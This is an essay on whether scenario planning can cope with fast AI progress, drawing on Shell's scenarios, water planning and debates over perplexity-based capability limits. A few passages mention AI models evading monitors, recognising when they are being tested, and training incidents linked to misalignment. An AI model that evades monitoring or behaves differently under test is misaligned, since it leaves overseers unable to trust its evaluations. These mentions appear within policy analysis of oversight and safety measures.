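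Scenarios rest on beliefs about causes, but a set of scenarios can include beliefs that contradict one another. In one scenario, AI research may get harder faster than AI gets better at it, and in another, AI may improve faster than the research gets harder. A planner who has prepared for both does not need to know in advance which will happen. Planners can also draw beliefs from the past that are not trends. Shell did not need a trend to conclude that a government with more oil revenue than it could spend might prefer to leave its oil in the ground.

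AI may change some of the relevant causes and not others, so each has to be examined separately. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, *Biological Anchors*, is a useful test. Cotra estimated how fast the computation available for training would grow, adjusted for better algorithms, and compared the result with several guesses at how much computation AGI would need, some of them based on the human brain. This gave a forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that nearly all the assumptions critics attacked have held up. Progress came from giant data centres, and better algorithms multiplied the effect of computing power, but the forecast date now looks about 20 years too late.

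Cotra's causal account thus held up longer than the date derived from it. A scenario based on it about a race to build data centres would still be usable, although its years would be wrong.

Other causes have barely changed so far. AI has not shortened the time a legislature needs to pass a law or given China and the United States a reason to trust each other. It has also had little effect on employment, as forecasters expected. Any of this could change, and a planner who assumes it will not should write that assumption down.

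The objection also depends on the causal belief that AI will automate research and thereby change the rules, so it fails if no causal belief can be trusted. Anyone who argues for that belief is using evidence about past uses of AI to describe a path from the present to a possible future. That is a scenario, and *AI 2027* is a detailed version of it.

The remaining part of the objection, the claim about speed, is also the strongest. Whether it holds depends on how much planners can foresee.

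### Rain that has already fallen

Wack thought that instability was the reason to use scenarios, because forecasts fail when the future becomes "a moving target". He cited a 1971 survey for *Harvard Business Review* in which executives expected American inflation to average nearly 4.5% over the decade and recessions to stay mild. Inflation averaged about 7%, and the recession that began in 1973 was the worst since the Second World War. He also cited a major oil company, known for careful analysis, that forecast oil demand in 1978, after one oil crisis. By 1984, actual demand was far outside the forecast range.

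These cases support Wack's claim that forecasts fail first when conditions are unstable, but they do not show that scenarios still work. To argue that scenarios do, Wack relied on what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold.

Wack's example of a predetermined element was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Its effects will reach Rishikesh, where the river leaves the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. They can be predicted because the rain has already fallen. Wack warned that there are seldom enough predetermined elements for a single forecast of the whole future, so planners should separate them from what is still uncertain and write scenarios about the rest. At Shell, one predetermined element was how slowly oil could be replaced.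 Even a crash programme on a wartime scale could not have delivered alternative fuels before the 1980s.

Chip plants and power stations are the obvious equivalents for AI, because they take years to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. In September 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for power from a Pennsylvania reactor that its owner then planned to restart in 2028. Cotra used planned data centres to estimate the growth of computing power, and they turned out to be a good guide.

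But a chip plant under construction, unlike rain that has already fallen, can still be delayed or cancelled. In 2022 Intel announced a plant in Ohio that was to open in 2025, and it later postponed production to 2030 or 2031. Planners can therefore use current construction to estimate the maximum future supply of chips more reliably than the minimum, since nobody can decide today to build an advanced plant and have chips from it next year.

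The larger difficulty is that computing power does not determine what AI can do with it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so a planner who had counted every chip plant correctly would still have missed the acceleration.

Models that companies have trained but not released may match Wack's rain more closely. If one laboratory has a capability, its rivals will probably have something similar before long, whether or not the first laboratory sells it. This may partly explain why company leaders forecast better than superforecasters, since they had already seen some of the next year's public models. Officials with the same access could plan with more certainty, though they still would not know how long the lag would be.

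Planners can also mistake an uncertain outcome for a predetermined one. Shell's team treated years of slow growth as implausible shortly before many countries experienced them. For AI, it is fairly safe to assume that computing power will increase, but scenarios should vary whether those increases keep improving models at the same rate.

### What water planners did

Hydrologists faced a similar problem when the climate began to change. Engineers designing dams and levees had long assumed that rivers would vary in future as they had in the past. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (*Science*, 2008), Christopher Milly and six colleagues argued that human-caused climate change had undermined this assumption, and that planners of water supplies and flood defences should no longer make it by default.

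The assumption matters in practice. A levee built to withstand a flood level with a 1% chance of being exceeded each year has a 26% chance of being overtopped at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the yearly chance is really 2%, the 30-year chance is 45%.

Planners changed their methods and kept planning. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River published a study of the river's next 50 years, using four scenarios for water supply. One kept the old assumption that flows would vary as they had over the past century. Two drew on tree rings, which record much older droughts, and one used climate models, which on average implied about 9% less water. RAND analysts then searched for the conditions in which the system would fail and the measures that would help in many of them.

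Some hydrologists disagreed that stationarity was dead. In 2014 Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis replied that it is "immortal", arguing that a planner who cannot predict how a river will change may do better with a stationary model and a wide margin for error than with a confident model of the change. Under American federal guidelines for estimating floods, revised in 2018, analysts still assume stationarity unless they have good evidence of a change they can quantify.

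A short record can also mislead when the process hasn't changed, as it did on the Colorado. In 1922 negotiators divided up the river after an unusually wet period and promised more water than it usually carries. If Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, METR's baseline is too low for a similar reason.

Water planning is good evidence that scenarios can be useful even when the underlying process is changing, but it is weak evidence about AI. Warming changes how often floods occur but not the physics of rain, so planners can use climate models to get some idea of what to expect. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of AI research. Rivers also change over decades, which gives planners time to revise a plan and build something, and AI may not leave that much time.

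### When conditions change faster than the plan

How badly a plan ages depends on how long planners take compared with how quickly AI improves. If a planning cycle lasts *L* months and task lengths double every *D* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during one cycle:

| Time between starting a plan and using it | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
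| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 21 months | 8 | 57 | 3,300 |
| 36 months | 35 | 1,000 | 1 million |

The largest figures should not be taken literally, because nobody could test AI on tasks that would take a person thousands of years. But they show that a three-year plan based on current capabilities can be reasonable at one rate of progress and useless at another.

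Delays of this length are common. The organisers of the fourth survey of AI researchers collected answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. So when Sarma and colleagues wrote their RAND report in early 2026, the latest published median was still 2047, although respondents to the fourth survey had already given a median of 2042 more than a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously, in a way closer to quantitative finance than to traditional technology forecasting, and looking for sudden breaks as well as extending trends.

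Planners can save time by updating only the parts of a scenario that are out of date. Dates and capability levels may need revision every month, but the account of what each government wants, or which official has the power to close a data centre, may stay accurate for years. Wack's team made a related change at Shell, adapting its scenarios to shorter periods when the time between decisions shrank.

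AI can also speed up the writing of scenarios. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, while its human authors directed, checked and revised the text. But writing is often not the slowest step. Officials still have to read the scenarios, argue about them, find money and pass laws, so a government that can produce new scenarios every week may just end up with more than it can discuss.

If each doubling takes less time than the one before, no fixed planning cycle can keep up for long, and triggers meant to start a new cycle may fire too late. The objection is right in that case, because planners probably cannot write useful new scenarios about a rapid takeoff once it is well under way.

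Officials can still use what they prepared earlier. Two days' warning of a flood is enough time to follow an evacuation plan, though not to design an embankment. For AI, the equivalent preparation includes deciding who may order a company to stop a training run, how inspectors would confirm that it had stopped, and who would call Beijing. Officials have to make these decisions before the takeoff begins, but they can do so without correctly forecasting the month in which they will need them.

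## Whether development without a known ceiling defeats scenario planning

A town can design its evacuation plan for the highest flood its engineers think possible. AI planners have no comparable maximum. It is tempting to conclude that no set of scenarios can cover AI development because the development is "unbounded", but the word can refer to three different problems:

- Capability has no known upper limit, so AI could rise past the most advanced scenario in any set.
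- Nobody can list everything AI might do or cause, so every set leaves something out.
- Development has no end state, so there is no final moment at which to judge whether a plan worked.

These problems need separate answers. For example, even if everyone knew the upper limit on capability, they might not know what AI could do just below it.

### Capability with no known limit

With *r* at 1.2, the toy takeoff equation used earlier gives infinite capability after about 55 months. The equation must fail before then because it leaves out whatever would slow the growth, so this result doesn't make it pointless to plan for month 56. Under the equation, the 17th doubling would take less than a month and the 30th less than a week. Companies need weeks or months to train a large model, so growth would probably have fallen behind the equation by then.

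In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation in *Science* that fitted about two thousand years of world population estimates. According to the equation, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The equation did well for a while, and in 1975 the true population exceeded its prediction. For 2020, though, it gives about 27 billion, more than three times the true figure, because birth rates had fallen for reasons the equation did not include. A planner in 1960 could have inferred from it that population growth would have to slow within 66 years, but not when or why.

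Money could slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He saw no level of spending at which the gains would stop, but if he is right, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the cost. If every step takes ten times the resources of the last and the first costs $1 billion, the sixth costs $100 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces in a year.

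Better methods make training cheaper. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A lack of money may therefore not stop progress soon.

Physics also limits how far computing can grow. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that chips made with existing technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient, which is fewer than eight doublings. Beyond that, growth in computing would require more energy or a new kind of chip. World energy use could double only about 13 times before it equalled all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

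These are limits on computing, however, and nobody knows how capable AI could become on a fixed number of chips. Physics rules out infinite capability, but any maximum it implies is too high to plan around. The most advanced scenario in a set will therefore always be somewhat arbitrary, and planners need to decide what to do if AI surpasses it.

### Outcomes nobody can list

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage distinguished "small worlds" from the "grand world" in which people live. In a small world, the person deciding can list every relevant state and the result of each action in each state. One of Savage's examples is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the cook has only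 six results to compare.

Savage thought people could not plan their whole lives, or even a picnic, by imagining every possible policy and every possible future and then choosing once and for all.

The earlier table of strategies for a plateau, a gradual takeoff and a rapid takeoff describes a small world. A planner can complete the list of scenarios by adding "something else", which philosophers of science call a catch-all. But nobody can write down the payoffs for a catch-all, because it does not describe anything in particular. Without those payoffs, a planner cannot find each strategy's worst outcome or largest regret.

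Expected value gives a partial answer. If the three original scenarios are equally likely, the trigger plan is worth one point more than early preparation. Let *q* be the probability of something else. Early preparation then overtakes the trigger plan only if it does better in the unlisted futures by more than (1 − *q*)/*q* points on average:

| Probability of something else | Advantage early preparation would need there |
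|---|---|
| 10% | 9 points |
| 30% | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 1 point |

A planner who thinks an unlisted future is unlikely can often ignore it, since nine points is nearly the whole range of the original table. Ignoring it is riskier if it could be far worse than anything in the table.

Recent experience suggests that surprises are common. OpenAI tracks its models by log-perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next in text held back from training, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.76 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens (e^0.76).

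GPT-3.5, with a score of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. At about 0.76, a later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that OpenAI "may not be testing for them today".

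A 10% probability for "something else" therefore looks much too low for a plan that has to last several years. Planners can reduce the chance of an outcome outside their scenarios by describing situations instead of abilities. Few scenarios would have named the exact problem that a model solved at 0.76, but one about "a model that gains a dangerous skill before anyone has a defence" covers many skills. Anything that doesn't fit even a description that broad still counts as "something else".

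### No end state, and Vinge's claim

People usually judge a plan by its results up to some date. Suppose one policy brings benefits worth 3 a year indefinitely, and another brings 5 a year for ten years and nothing afterwards. After ten years the second policy is ahead 50 to 30, but after twenty years the first is ahead 60 to 50. If development never stabilizes, any date for the comparison is arbitrary.

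Climate planning has this problem too. Many climate scenarios stop at 2100, although the climate will keep changing after that. Planners usually deal with this by asking what condition a plan leaves things in at the end of the scenario, such as how much carbon is in the air. They can do this because they have some idea of what later generations could do about the carbon.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within 30 years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He expected this intelligence to create still greater intelligence, more quickly each time, and argued that no existing model of reality could predict what would happen after that. If he is right, nobody can say whether the state of the world just before superintelligence is good.

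Vinge's claim is too strong if it means that nothing is predictable. Vinge himself predicted that after superhuman intelligence arrives, progress would speed up and the human era would end. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict the result, because the player knows that the grandmaster wants to win. Planners would similarly need to know what a superintelligence wants, and with current alignment methods they might not. A month-by-month story about the years after superintelligence therefore deserves little trust, but a claim such as "an AI that wants more computing power will probably get it" may still be reasonable.

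*Plan A* accepts that predicting a policy's effects near superhuman AI is immensely difficult. It compares the task to working out how to fight a third world war, which armed forces still try to do. The comparison works well for the period leading up to superintelligence but less well for what follows, because the enemy in a war game has human abilities and fairly familiar aims.

Vinge also left some room for planning. Although he thought nobody could prevent the change, he wrote that people still had the "freedom to establish initial conditions". On that view, planners should concentrate on the years before prediction fails.

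### Three replies and one bad year

Suppose a government adopts a plan in January 2028 for the year ahead. The length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months, so the plan covers AI that can complete tasks up to ten times as long as in January, about a year's growth. The doubling time then falls to 1.8 months. AI passes the plan's upper limit at the end of June and reaches 100 times January's level by the end of the year. In August it gains an ability that nobody on the planning team had described.

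One reply to the objection is to plan only up to a chosen level of capability and write the next plan as AI approaches that level. In the example, this gives the government a usable plan for six months instead of 12. Officials would have nothing to follow in July if the plan ended with a description of its most advanced scenario. The plan could still guide them if it ended by ordering companies to stop training more capable models until a new plan is ready, provided that officials can measure the level and enforce the order. Plan A includes a version of this order, a pause at roughly the level of top human experts.

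Stopping at a chosen level is a good way to handle the lack of a known maximum, but it doesn't give planners a complete list of possible abilities. The unexpected ability could just as easily have appeared in May, when AI was still well within the planned range.

Another reply is to settle now only those questions that cannot wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, resources in space and digital beings whose welfare might matter. They argue that not all of these decisions can be left to later planners with superintelligent advisers, because some challenges arise early and some opportunities to act are lost early.

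If a century of progress took five years, technology would change 20 times as fast as before. A law that took 18 months to pass would arrive after 30 years' worth of change. The government in the example could sort its decisions like this:

| Decision | When the chance to decide closes | When to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a training run | When officials first need to stop one | Before the year begins |
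| Whether companies may publish model weights | At publication, since nobody can recall the copies | Before the year begins |
| How countries will share resources in space | Perhaps once one country is clearly ahead | Before the year begins, if possible |
| Whether to approve a drug that AI designs in November | It stays open | When the drug exists |

This works fairly well in August. The rule on weights applies to any model, so a company cannot publish the new model's weights without a review, even though nobody foresaw what the model could do. The government only had to identify which choices it would be unable to make later, without predicting how development would end.

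But planners can miss a chance to act because they don't know they have it. If the unexpected ability breaks a common form of encryption, anyone who copied encrypted messages years earlier can read them, and those messages needed better protection before they were sent. Later planners may also be less independent than this reply assumes. If they get most of their information from AI advisers, they will be better informed only if the advisers are honest. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that AI companies have no good plan for keeping people in charge once they have built superintelligence.

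A third reply is to prefer actions that keep options open. A government that delays the release of a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. Sarma and colleagues recommend flexibility to change objectives, adaptiveness to unexpected developments and robustness to shocks. They consider the first two especially important when timelines are short and uncertain, and warn that fixed investments, even sound ones, will not be enough if AI develops faster than expected.

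Preparations for one threat recently turned out to help against a different one. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US standards agency, NIST, had already begun publishing replacement standards in 2024 because quantum computers might one day break the older methods. The new weaknesses do not affect these standards. The two companies plan to switch their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

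This was partly luck, since the new standards happen to rely on different mathematics. The switch also takes months, even for companies with strong reasons to hurry. In the 2028 example, AI would become about ten times as capable in the six months after the plan ran out, and officials might still be choosing among their options when the next surprise arrived. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI comes within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend, and they see this as a reason for urgency.

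### Setting a ceiling by agreement

If AI has no known ceiling, developers could agree on one. On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed that developers use perplexity as a common measure and commit not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would later agree on further limits. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, added the broader principle that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as safety measures improved and human abilities grew.

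OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the plan a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair comment on the long run, because developers could keep raising the limits. But even a temporary limit would help planners a good deal, because they would know how much development the next plan has to cover.

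Perplexity is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next token worse than even a small version of GPT-3, so by this standard AI overtook people years ago. Pachocki also acknowledges an "unknown floor", as Mint's *Explained* reports. Some text is unpredictable, so the score cannot reach zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has closed half the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but only 22% of it if the floor is 0.40. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger increases in intelligence near the floor, so a slightly looser limit could allow a much more capable model.

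Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures but objected to relying on this measure, which he calls pretraining loss. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Faisal gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own index:

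| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. That is a serious weakness in a ceiling, because planners want it to set an upper bound.

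Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model would have infinite perplexity if it gave zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Anthropic's larger pretrained models have scored as less misaligned in automated tests, though Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests.

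Larsen and colleagues agree with much of this but think the limit would do more good than harm. Their main concern is an overhang, a stock of improved methods that companies discover during the limit but do not use. If the limit ended, companies could apply all of them at once, so Larsen and colleagues would prefer to also restrict research on better training methods.

In the 2028 example, a perplexity limit set in January might keep AI within the planned range for longer than six months. It might also fail completely if the faster progress came from reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If the limit held until June and then failed, the overhang could carry AI past the top of the range within weeks.

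The limit would also have to bind every leading developer. The White House Accord, which six American companies signed in September 2026, commits them to common safety standards, but Donald Trump described it as "morally binding", not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Chinese developers have not signed it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If the gaps were the same in January 2028, they could reach an American limit between that summer and early 2029.

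Kaplan would rather track several things at once, including capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Kaplan would combine this with Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. This would limit the speed of development without capping capability, which may suit planners better. Suppose in 2028 each doubling comes from one new model that helps build the next. A wait of about 55 days per model would stretch the doubling time from 1.8 months back to 3.6, and the plan would last the year it was written for. The real delay would be shorter, because older models would keep helping with research during the wait. The unexpected ability would still arrive, but testers would have almost two months to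 look for it before the model began work on its successor.
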